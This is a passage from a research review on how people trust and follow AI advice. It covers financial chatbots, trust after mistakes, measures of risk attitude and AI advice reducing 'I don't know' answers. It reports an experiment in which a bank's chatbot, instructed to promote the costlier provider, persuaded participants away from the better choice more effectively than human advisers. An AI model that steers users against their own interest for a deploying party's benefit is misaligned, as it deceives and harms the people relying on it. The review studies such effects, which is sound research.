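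In this invented example, provider A takes £1 of each payment and 4% of the final value, while provider B takes £4 and 1%. The table shows how much of each payment is left after both fees, before any market gains or losses.

| Payment | Provider A | Provider B | Better provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £49 × 0.96 = £47.04 | £46 × 0.99 = £45.54 | A |
| £200 | £199 × 0.96 = £191.04 | £196 × 0.99 = £194.04 | B |

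The market multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so the better provider stays better whether prices rise or fall. The right choice therefore doesn't depend on participants' willingness to take risks, which makes this one of the few investment experiments with an indisputably correct answer.

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment by Greubel and colleagues with 3,700 participants. Without advice, 64% chose the better provider. That share rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot was instructed to promote the better provider, and fell by 29.3 points, to about a third, when it was instructed to promote the worse one. Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice, but this made no detectable difference.

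Human advisers working for a commission were less persuasive than the bank's chatbot. People advised by the chatbot chose correctly 9.9 points more often when both kinds of adviser promoted the better provider, and 13.6 points less often when both promoted the worse one. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's persuasiveness but did not match it.

The experiment varied whether participants had a reason to distrust the chatbot, but not necessarily how much they trusted it. They may have trusted the bank's chatbot as much as the neutral one, or they may have trusted it less and followed it anyway because its argument sounded right. Greubel and colleagues tend to attribute the chatbot's advantage over humans to its argument. They had an AI model score how persuasive each conversation was, and the scores accounted for a considerable part of the gap. But the scoring model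 was GPT-5 mini, which also powered the chatbot, so it may have given higher scores to its own style.

The investor in this experiment could not easily check the recommendation and had little to judge it by except a fluent explanation of fees. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people could judge the decision for themselves, and greater trust in the chatbot did not lead to different donations. An AI may have more influence when people cannot tell the right answer, whatever they think of AI, but these two experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

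### What a visible mistake does to trust

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the experiments that made algorithm aversion a well-known idea. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) recounts the main result. After seeing an algorithm and a human make the same forecasting errors, participants were quicker to avoid the algorithm, even when it was clearly the better forecaster. One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take a machine's mistake as proof that it doesn't work but blame a person's mistake on circumstances.

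Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Han and Ko reconcile the two findings by their timing. Before people have seen an algorithm perform, they rely on their expectations, which are high for calculations and forecasts. Aversion appears once they have seen it fail. People are also less keen on algorithms for subjective or creative judgements.

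A sharp loss of trust after one mistake can be rational. If trust is treated as an estimate of accuracy, and the woman's opinion of the chatbot is as firm as if she had seen it get 8 of 10 questions right, she expects it to be right 80% of the time. Another right answer would raise her estimate to 9 of 11, or 82%, while a wrong answer would lower it to 8 of 11, or 73%. The mistake would change her estimate four times as much as the success because she already expected a success.

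The more accurate the woman expects the chatbot to be, the more an error lowers her trust compared with how much a correct answer raises it. A sensible person's trust in any adviser they thought was good would also be slow to build and quick to lose, as people often say of trust in AI. The participants in the 2015 experiments were wrong to judge the algorithm more harshly than a human forecaster who had made the same errors. Even if the woman lowers her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy, she may still have reason to follow its advice, because it may still be more accurate than she is.

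Han and Ko used simulated financial advice to test how trust changes after a mistake and after an explanation. In their first experiment, 189 people compared human and algorithmic advisers and initially favoured the algorithm. In the second, 294 people received advice over three rounds, and the researchers varied whether the advice was accurate and whether an explanation followed a mistake. A single mistake lowered trust substantially, and accuracy accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust ratings. An explanation restored trust, with some evidence that trust rose above its level before the mistake. People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the mistake and regained more after the explanation.

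If people trust an adviser more after it explains a mistake than they did before the mistake, that should be a concern, because a good explanation of one mistake does not make the next recommendation more accurate. Repairing trust is useful if the person overreacted or if somebody has fixed the fault. Otherwise, it restores reliance that the mistake had rightly reduced.

Han and Ko also measured only intended reliance. Their second experiment provides evidence that mistakes reduce trust in an AI, but it can't show whether people judge an AI more harshly than a human, because it varied the accuracy and the explanation but not the kind of adviser.

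People can only react to mistakes that they find out about. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback more than halved the influence of the assistant that was always wrong. Shaw and Nave found that participants rejected more faulty answers when they were given feedback and also paid for accuracy. In many real decisions, people get feedback late or not at all.

### From one decision to the next

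Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust repeatedly to see whether it predicted the next decision. Participants each worked through 30 problems. Laypeople with degrees answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. Both groups followed the two-step procedure, with advice from a simulated AI that also stated its confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

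The researchers looked only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. People switched to the AI's answer more often when their last trust rating was higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the experiment. Higher trust also went with more over-reliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

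This experiment collected each trust rating before the decision it predicted, which is a clear advantage over collecting ratings at the end. But Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust rating and correlated each rating with the average behaviour at that rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so the correlation could reach 0.9 even if trust only weakly predicted any single choice. The correlations therefore can't be compared with the 0.425 from the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*.

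Because the correlations pool decisions from different people, they also cannot separate the effect of a rise in one person's trust from a lasting difference between trusting and distrustful people. Some people trusted the AI throughout, and they contributed many of the high-trust decisions. There were only 30 people in each of the two science versions and 20 doctors, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence.

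Srinivasan and Thomason call very high or very low trust a cognitive bias. A simpler reading of the doctors' figures is that people with greater trust accept more advice of any quality, so they reject correct advice less often but accept incorrect advice more often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person, and here they were close. The AI was right 71% of the time in the problems with well-calibrated confidence, and the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own.

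### Adapting the advice to the person's trust

If trust makes people careless in predictable ways, an AI could compensate by presenting its advice differently. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in further experiments, where the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer when a person's trust was below 5. In these moments, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than in a group that got no explanations, and the accuracy of final decisions was 10% to 19% higher.

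When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance in these cases fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Using both kinds of explanation, each at the appropriate time, gave the best results across all disagreements.

Doctors who saw supporting explanations for every diagnosis became less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them. Because an AI can argue plausibly for a wrong answer, a supporting explanation mainly helps people who would otherwise dismiss the advice without thinking.

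Part of the benefit may have come from waiting. When a supporting explanation was on the screen, people had to wait 15 seconds before they could submit a final answer. In a separate experiment with the science questions, a ten-second pause with no new information reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the AI's answer saying that it was thinking did not help.

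Comparing only the low-trust or high-trust moments is also a problem, because the explanations could have changed people's later trust, and so changed which decisions counted as low-trust or high-trust in each group. The results for all disagreements avoid this problem. They were mostly in the same direction, though the improvements from reasons against the AI's answer were smaller.

Srinivasan and Thomason report that the approach also worked with a real language model in place of the simulated AI. However, it required people to rate their trust after every problem, which few chatbot users would tolerate. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, they could not reliably tell when it was very high or very low.

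## Do people who like risk rely more on AI?

There is little evidence that people who like risk rely more on AI. In the most direct test, a paid experiment, people could switch to an AI's answer, and those who liked taking risks switched about as often as everyone else. In surveys, people who take more financial risks do report more trust in AI. There may be no general link, because following AI advice is sometimes the risky choice and sometimes the safe one. Risk propensity is also hard to measure.

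### How researchers measure risk propensity

The simplest way to measure risk propensity is with a questionnaire. People might be asked, for example, how willing they are to take risks in general, or how likely they would be to go white-water rafting when the river is high. One widely used questionnaire, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), has separate questions about money, health, social life and other areas, because someone who gambles may still be afraid to contradict her boss.

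Economists often prefer to measure risk propensity by watching people choose between lotteries. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an experiment on AI advice, used a well-known set of choices devised by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first choice and rises by 10 points with each further choice. The safe lottery is worth more on average until that chance passes 40% ($1.76 against $1.60), and the risky one is worth more from 50% ($1.98 against $1.80). Someone who cares only about the average switches to the risky lottery at the fifth choice, and someone who switches later is risk-averse. The experimenters then play one of the chosen lotteries for real money.

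In the balloon task, people pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns money, but the balloon may burst, and then they lose what they have earned on that balloon. People who pump more often count as more willing to take risks.

People who kept pumping mostly did not also choose the risky lotteries and describe themselves as risk-takers, which suggests that these methods don't measure the same tendency. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on more than 350 measures from long-running surveys. The table shows the average correlations they found.

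| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A questionnaire and a behavioural task | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

A correlation of 0.06 means that one measure accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their behaviour in each task, and the rankings from different tasks agreed barely more than random rankings would.

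The behavioural tasks are unreliable, which is part of the problem. Bagaïni and colleagues put their reliability at 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questionnaires, on a scale where 1 means no random error. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.25 halves any correlation with another variable, so a true correlation of 0.30 between risk propensity and reliance on AI would appear as 0.15 at most. But reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed, so the measures probably capture different things. People answering a questionnaire can draw on memories of many situations, whereas a task records a few choices in an artificial game, where skill with numbers may matter as much as a taste for risk.

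Questionnaires are probably better for studying a lasting tendency. Frey and colleagues found a general factor in people's questionnaire answers that was stable over six months and related to real habits such as smoking. Still, a result from one measure of risk propensity may not hold with another.

### Perceived risk, stakes and unknown odds

*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) distinguishes risk propensity from perceived risk. The stakes are different from both. The woman with the savings could think the fund equally risky whether she invested £100 or £10,000, but a bad outcome would hurt her far more if she had invested £10,000.

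*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose one bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first bag, even if they can choose which colour to bet on and so have no reason to expect worse odds from the second. Relying on a chatbot without knowing how accurate it is resembles betting on the second bag. Someone who loves roulette, where the odds are known, might still dislike relying on such a chatbot.

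### Why theory gives no single prediction

Economists usually represent attitudes to risk with a *utility function*, which describes how much a person values each sum of money. To maximise expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. If she is risk-averse, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

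Suppose the woman answers a question that pays £100 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She is right 60% of the time and the AI 75%, and she must decide in advance whose answer will count. Her expected utility is:

with the AI's answer: 0.75 × u(100) + 0.25 × u(0)

with her own answer: 0.60 × u(100) + 0.40 × u(0)

The difference in expected utility is 0.15 × [u(100) − u(0)], which is positive for anyone who prefers £100 to nothing. People who like risk and people who avoid it should therefore make the same choice, because both options are gambles for the same prize and the AI offers a better chance of winning it.

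Ambiguity aversion could justify refusing, but only if the 75% is uncertain. Suppose 75% is her best guess, but the AI's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If she judges the AI by the worst case, she will compare 50% with her own 60% and keep her answer. This assumes she knows her own accuracy. If she is just as unsure about that, ambiguity aversion gives her no clear reason to prefer her own answer.

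Risk attitude does matter when the advice is about which risk to take. Suppose an AI recommends a 50% chance of £100 over a certain £40. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, follows the advice because the gamble averages £50. A risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of the money she receives rejects it, because the gamble gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the certain £40 gives her √40, or about 6.3. If the AI recommends the certain £40 instead, she follows the advice and the risk-neutral person rejects it.

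| The AI recommends | Risk-neutral person | Person with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of £100 | Follows | Declines |
| A certain £40 | Declines | Follows |

People who avoid risk would seem to rely less on AI if an experimenter looked only at cases where it recommended the gamble, and more if the experimenter looked only at cases where it recommended the certain £40. If the AI recommended each option half the time, people who avoid risk and people who like it would both follow half of its advice. The correlation between risk attitude and reliance would then be zero, even though risk attitude had determined every decision.

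### What people did with the advice

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) ran an experiment much like the £100 question example. They paid 216 people in the UK 20p for each correct answer to 40 yes-or-no questions. Half were about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, and half were about whether the home team had won a football match. Participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, which happened 2,669 times. Participants also described their willingness to take risks in a questionnaire.

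Participants switched to the AI's answer in 45% of these disagreements. Risk-taking did not predict who switched, as expected-utility theory implies when every correct answer earns the same amount. But the estimate is imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Each additional unit on the risk measure multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.2, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.7 to 2.1.

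Participants would have earned more by switching every time, since the AI was right in 62% of the disagreements. Risk-averse people had no more reason to hold back than anyone else. But nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was, so ambiguity aversion, which Kornowicz and Thommes did not measure, may have contributed to their reluctance.

Participants who liked risk did have different preferences about the AI's design. About half of the participants could choose who would select the information the AI used. In this group, those who liked risk were more likely to choose an algorithm, alone or together with human experts, over experts alone. However, participants relied on the AI to a similar extent whoever had selected its information.

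Testing the prediction about risky and safe recommendations requires varying the advice and measuring people's risk attitudes beforehand. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, came close to doing this. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed in a simulation. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise their portfolios, which 81% did. The type of recommendation did not detectably change how far participants moved towards the advice.

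That average could hide opposite reactions. People who like risk may have welcomed the aggressive advice and resisted the conservative advice, while cautious people did the reverse. Choi and colleagues asked participants to rate their risk tolerance from 0 to 10, but their main analysis uses these ratings only as a control variable. This adjusts for any tendency of risk-tolerant people to end up with riskier portfolios, without testing whether they follow aggressive advice more closely than conservative advice.

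Risk attitude might also affect how trust changes with experience. Alarcon and Jessup (2023), in *Propensity to trust and risk aversion*, tracked people's judgements of trustworthiness and their risk-taking behaviour over time. Trust propensity was related to people's initial judgements but not to their initial behaviour. Risk aversion was related to neither at the start, but was related to how quickly both changed. The study examined trust in general, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for AI advice. If it does, an experiment without feedback, like the one by Kornowicz and Thommes, would be unlikely to detect it, because participants would have no new evidence to react to.

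### What people say about AI

In surveys, risk-takers seem somewhat more favourable to AI. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) surveyed 289 people in China and 288 in the United States. Participants completed the financial and social parts of DOSPERT and rated their trust in AI from 1 to 5, once for software such as chatbots and once for physical machines such as robots and drones.

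People who were more willing to take financial risks trusted AI software more in both the United States (coefficient 0.31) and China (0.05). These coefficients differ so much that the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale. Social risk-taking was unrelated to trust in software in either country. Trust in physical machines was positively associated with financial risk-taking among Americans and with social risk-taking among Chinese participants.

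The link between financial risk-taking and trust in software may be real. Some people tend to give high ratings to everything, which could create a link between any two questionnaires, but that habit should also have linked social risk-taking to trust in software, and it didn't. However, Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who sought less risk trusted automated systems more.

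Zhang and colleagues also tried to compare risk propensity with trust propensity. The comparison is of little use for the American sample, because answers to the four trust propensity questions were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.26, compared with 0.72 in China). In any case, the study measured an attitude and gave participants no advice to follow or reject.

*Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 406 people about adopting self-driving cars, which it classed as high-risk AI, and recommendation algorithms, which it classed as low-risk. Most people leaned towards caution, but their risk aversion varied with their social and economic background and with the technology. This fits the idea behind DOSPERT that a person's willingness to take risks can differ from one area to another. The survey is weak evidence about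 reliance on advice because it was about adoption, and a passenger in a self-driving car has handed over the decision altogether.

### When the decision seems risky

People seem more reluctant to involve AI when they think a mistake would be serious. These findings are about perceived risk or stakes, and they don't show that cautious people rely on AI less than bold people do.

Chua, Pal and Banerjee (2023), in *AI-enabled investment advice*, showed 368 people a simulated AI recommendation to buy either blue-chip stocks (shares in large, established companies) or penny stocks (very cheap, speculative shares). They measured whether people intended to accept the advice, not whether they invested. A favourable attitude to AI seemed to be enough for people to intend to accept advice on blue-chip stocks, whereas for penny stocks it was necessary but not sufficient.

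This could mean that people want stronger reasons to trust an AI when more can go wrong, or that many people don't want penny stocks, whoever recommends them. To tell which, the experimenters would have needed an AI that advised some participants against buying penny stocks. Participants should resist that advice if they distrust AI in risky situations, but welcome it if they simply dislike penny stocks.

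Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults about 17 tasks. Participants rated how objective each task was, how risky an error would be, and how much AI should be involved, from 0 (only a human) to 100 (only AI). Preferred AI involvement averaged 67 for searching for information, 40 for investing a pension fund's money and 22 for delivering a court judgment.

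Among tasks that people saw as equally objective, they wanted less AI involvement in those they saw as riskier. The standardised coefficient was −0.70, which is large. Without the adjustment for objectivity, the link is much weaker, and the published averages for the 17 tasks give a correlation of about −0.30. One reason is that participants saw little risk in composing a song or writing a novel, yet wanted mostly humans to do both. The analysis also compares tasks rather than people, so we can't tell from it whether people who see more risk in a given task, such as investing, want less AI involvement in it than people who see less.

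*Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2023) surveyed 265 US healthcare workers in 2021 and found that those who saw more risk in AI were less inclined to use it in clinical decisions (a path coefficient of −0.347). Perceived risk was not significantly related to trust, so it may discourage people from using AI even if they trust it as much as their colleagues do. But only about 17% of the respondents had used AI in their practice, so most were describing what they expected to do.

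### Wanting a chance to be exactly right

People may also reject an algorithm because they want a different kind of gamble. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants and argue that people have *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12.

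Suppose an algorithm's estimates of house prices are always wrong by £4,000. A human expert is exactly right half the time and wrong by £10,000 the other half, so her average error is larger, at £5,000. But if a client's displeasure equals the square root of the error in thousands of pounds, the algorithm causes him √4 = 2 units of displeasure each time, and the expert causes an average of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. He will prefer the expert because she might be exactly right.

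Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes how Dietvorst and Bharti tested this. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the outcomes became harder to predict, the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast fell, and more participants chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be exactly right. Because these experiments measured choices, they are stronger evidence about behaviour than the surveys. But participants could only choose whose forecast to use, and could not adjust their own after seeing the algorithm's.

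*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), a follow-up with 16 studies, describes people as "risk-seeking over error". In one study, participants learned how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, but the most common number was five, and 68% of participants predicted five or very close to it. Someone trying to avoid large errors would have guessed lower. In two similar studies, participants who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common value, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

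Willingness to take risks with forecast errors is different from risk propensity as DOSPERT or a lottery task measures it. A person could keep all her money in a savings account and still prefer a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti's argument also applies only when forecasts can be nearly right. An answer to a yes-or-no question is either right or wrong, so the adviser who is right more often also has the better chance of giving a perfect answer.

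The same preference could make people rely on AI more if they come to believe it is more likely to be exactly right. Dietvorst suggests that people may expect this of systems that learn and improve. But much of the uncertainty in investment remains however good the forecaster is, so the woman may still prefer a hunch that could be exactly right about the fund's value in a year to a forecast that is usually closer.

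## Does AI advice change how much risk people take?

AI advice can make people take more or less risk, depending mostly on what the AI recommends. Little evidence supports the popular idea that people gamble more because they can blame the AI. In the experiments that come closest to testing it, people took less risk with an AI partner than alone, and those who felt more responsible took more risk. Access to AI also makes people much less likely to say "I don't know", even when a wrong answer costs them money. This is probably because they believe the AI's answer, not because they have become more willing to take risks.

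### Why advice might change risk-taking

If the woman with the savings moves her £10,000 into shares after talking to the chatbot, she takes a risk she would not have taken alone. There are several possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions. She may simply have followed its recommendation, or felt that a loss would be partly the chatbot's fault. The conversation may also have made her more confident in her own judgement, or given her useful information, such as how often shares have lost money over 20 years.

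| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Compliance | People take more risk after risky advice and less after cautious advice |
| Shifted blame | People take more risk with an AI than alone, because they feel less responsible |
| Greater confidence | People take more risk when advice makes them surer, even if the advice is wrong |
| Better information | People take more of the risks that are worth taking and fewer of the others |

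Sharing responsibility could also make people more careful. Someone who decides with a friend may avoid a gamble because the friend would lose money too.

### Risky and cautious recommendations

The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues is the best test of compliance, because participants were randomly assigned to see either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation. The aggressive one put 60% of the money in high-risk products, and the conservative one put in 20%. About 37% of the overall difference between the two recommendations carried over into participants' final portfolios.

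| | Difference between the recommendations | Difference between final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points |

With a £10,000 pension, people who saw the aggressive recommendation would hold about £1,370 more in high-risk products than people who saw the conservative one. The aggressive group could expect higher returns, but only by taking more risk. The *Sharpe ratio*, which measures the return above that of a safe product per unit of volatility, did not detectably differ between the groups.

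Better information probably doesn't explain these results. Both recommendations came from AI models that had the same table of products as the participants, so neither contained new facts about the products. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation also made no detectable difference.

The aggressive recommendation came from GPT-4 Turbo and the conservative one from GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 for GPT-4o. So the risk people take with their pensions could depend partly on which model they ask, and even on which answer it gives that time.

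Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice makes people bolder or more cautious overall. The average effect would depend on what AI systems usually recommend and on how much risk people would take without them.

Encouragement can also increase risk-taking without a specific recommendation. In *The robot made me do it*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2020) gave 180 students the balloon task. Some students played alone, some next to a humanoid robot that only gave the instructions, and some next to a robot that also urged them on with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" The median number of pumps was 1.23 times as high with the encouraging robot as for students playing alone. The robot that only gave instructions made almost no difference, so a robot's presence alone doesn't seem to increase risk-taking.

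The encouragement was good advice in this game. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, and each pump earned a penny. Someone who plans to stop after k pumps therefore earns, on average:

k × (128 − k) / 128 pence

Expected earnings per balloon are highest at 64 pumps, at 32p. The robot encouraged students who had stopped before 50 pumps to keep pumping, when most of them would have gained by doing so. Students with the encouraging robot burst more balloons but earned 1.2 times as much as those who played alone.

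Students playing alone typically pumped about 19% less on the balloon after a burst than on the one before it, but those with the encouraging robot did not detectably cut back. That helped them in this game, but the same encouragement would be harmful in one that rewarded caution. Hanoch and colleagues did not test whether a robot could also persuade people to take less risk.

### Do people take risks because they can blame the AI?

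Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking*, report four experiments with the balloon task. In one, 100 people played alone, with a human partner and with an AI partner. They took the most risk alone, less with the AI and the least with the human. Another experiment randomly assigned 151 people to one kind of partner, and those with an AI again took more risk than those with a human. The title is therefore true only in comparison with human partners, not with playing alone.

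A further experiment with 199 people measured how responsible participants felt for the task. Those with an AI partner felt more responsible than those with a human partner, and people who felt more responsible took more risk. The standardised effect on risk-taking of having an AI partner instead of a human one was 0.42. It fell to 0.26 with felt responsibility held constant, so responsibility accounted for about 38% of the effect.

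People took less risk with the AI than alone, and those who felt less responsible took less risk. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people take risks because they can blame the AI. A better explanation may be that people are careful with a human partner because that person could lose too, while an AI could not. Geng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The last experiment added feedback. Participants learned that they had succeeded or failed, rated their responsibility, and played again. After success, those with an AI partner felt more responsible than those with a human partner, and this explained part of their greater risk-taking (indirect effect 0.082, confidence interval 0.025 to 0.162). People seem to have kept more of the credit for themselves when their partner was an AI. After failure, the two groups felt about equally responsible, and the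 indirect effect was close to zero (0.009, confidence interval −0.033 to 0.061).

After failure, when blame should matter most, people with an AI partner did not hold themselves less responsible than people with a human partner. The regression also showed no sign that the gap in risk-taking between the AI and human groups depended on the feedback. If the gap was as large after failure, something other than responsibility must have contributed to it.

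The evidence that feeling responsible mediates the effect is also only correlational. Geng and colleagues varied the partner but only measured how responsible people felt, so making a bold choice may have led people to feel more responsible, rather than the reverse. Nobody in these experiments had to justify a loss to a boss or a client. Blame may matter more to a fund manager who can tell a client that the software recommended the purchase.

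A sense of control may matter too. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 55 students played the balloon task both by pressing a key for every pump and by starting a computer that kept pumping until they stopped it. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. The difference may be partly due to timing, since people may stop early if the balloon keeps growing while they react.

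In a second experiment, Chen and Zhang kept the automatic pumping but varied how much control participants had over how it started. At one extreme, participants chose when to press and which key to use, and at the other, the pumping started by itself. With less control, people had a weaker sense of agency (the feeling of controlling an action and its effects) and took less risk. A third experiment added a decision aid, and people felt more in control and took more risk when the aid was more reliable. These results fit those of Geng and colleagues, who also found that people took more risk when they felt the outcome was their own doing. But most of this research is about automated pumping and partners, so it may not apply to someone who receives a recommendation and makes the final decision alone.

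### Better bets without more bets

Good information doesn't necessarily change how much risk people take overall. Suppose someone can bet on her team in 100 basketball games, and the team will win 50 of them.

| | Bets won | Bets lost | Wins she passed on | Losses she avoided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 35 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 60% |
| With good advice | 42 | 18 | 8 | 32 | 74% |

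She places 60 bets in both cases. An experimenter who counted only her bets would conclude that the advice had no effect, although it made her decisions much better.

Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, similarly found that AI recommendations improved people's decisions but had only a limited effect on how much risk they took. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. They had a highly reliable AI, a less reliable AI or no AI. Participants also gave the advice less weight than it deserved.

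The more reliable AI made participants better at telling good bets from bad ones. It also made them more likely to follow its advice to pass, but not its advice to bet. Elder et al. point out that the pay rewarded risk-taking. People who already wanted to bet needed little encouragement, so the advice helped mainly by identifying which games to pass on. In a game that rewarded caution, advice to bet might have been more useful.

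### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied declining to answer as another way to avoid a mistake. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. Some could consult an AI, which the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

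The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the columns with money at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No money, no AI | No money, AI | Money, no AI | Money, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Money and confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
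| Payment rule repeated at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI had a large effect in every experiment. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared unrequested, as it now does above many search results.

Declining is the safe option only when errors cost something. Without money at stake, a wrong guess cost participants nothing. With money at stake, answering was a gamble, and someone with a probability p of being right could expect to earn:

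10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is positive only if p is above 50%. A person who cares only about the average payment should therefore answer when she is more than 50% sure and decline otherwise. A risk-averse person should want to be somewhat surer before answering.

In the experiment that repeated the payment rule, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which leaves 32% wrong. They lost about half a cent per question on average. People with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question. Over six questions, people lost about 36 cents with AI and about 3 cents without it.

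In the groups without money at stake, people with AI gave correct answers only a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5%). So besides making bad guesses where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

AI advice seems to lead people to take more risk mainly by making them more confident. One experiment asked people how sure they were of each answer, from 0 to 100. With money at stake, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it. Someone who is 38% sure should expect to lose about 2.5 cents by answering, while someone who is 74% sure should expect to gain almost 5 cents. People with AI were wrong about their chances, but answering made sense given what they believed. Shaw and Nave's participants also became more confident with a chatbot that was often wrong.

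Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants couldn't have known this beforehand, and many would have had good experiences with other chatbots. The researchers also put the questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5, which were often right on all but the hardest one. With one of those models, participants might have gained by answering. No one has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, though it would do much less harm then.

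### What penalties for errors changed

Putting money at stake made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. When the researchers explained the rule only once, at the start, people still consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they did not decline significantly more often.

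Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three experiments that tested this. Money increased declining by roughly similar amounts with and without AI, but people with AI started from almost zero and stayed far below the others.

The sums were small, so larger penalties might have a larger effect. The experiments also introduced the penalty for wrong answers together with a reward for correct ones, which gave people a reason to answer rather than decline. A penalty alone might therefore lead people to decline more often than these results suggest.

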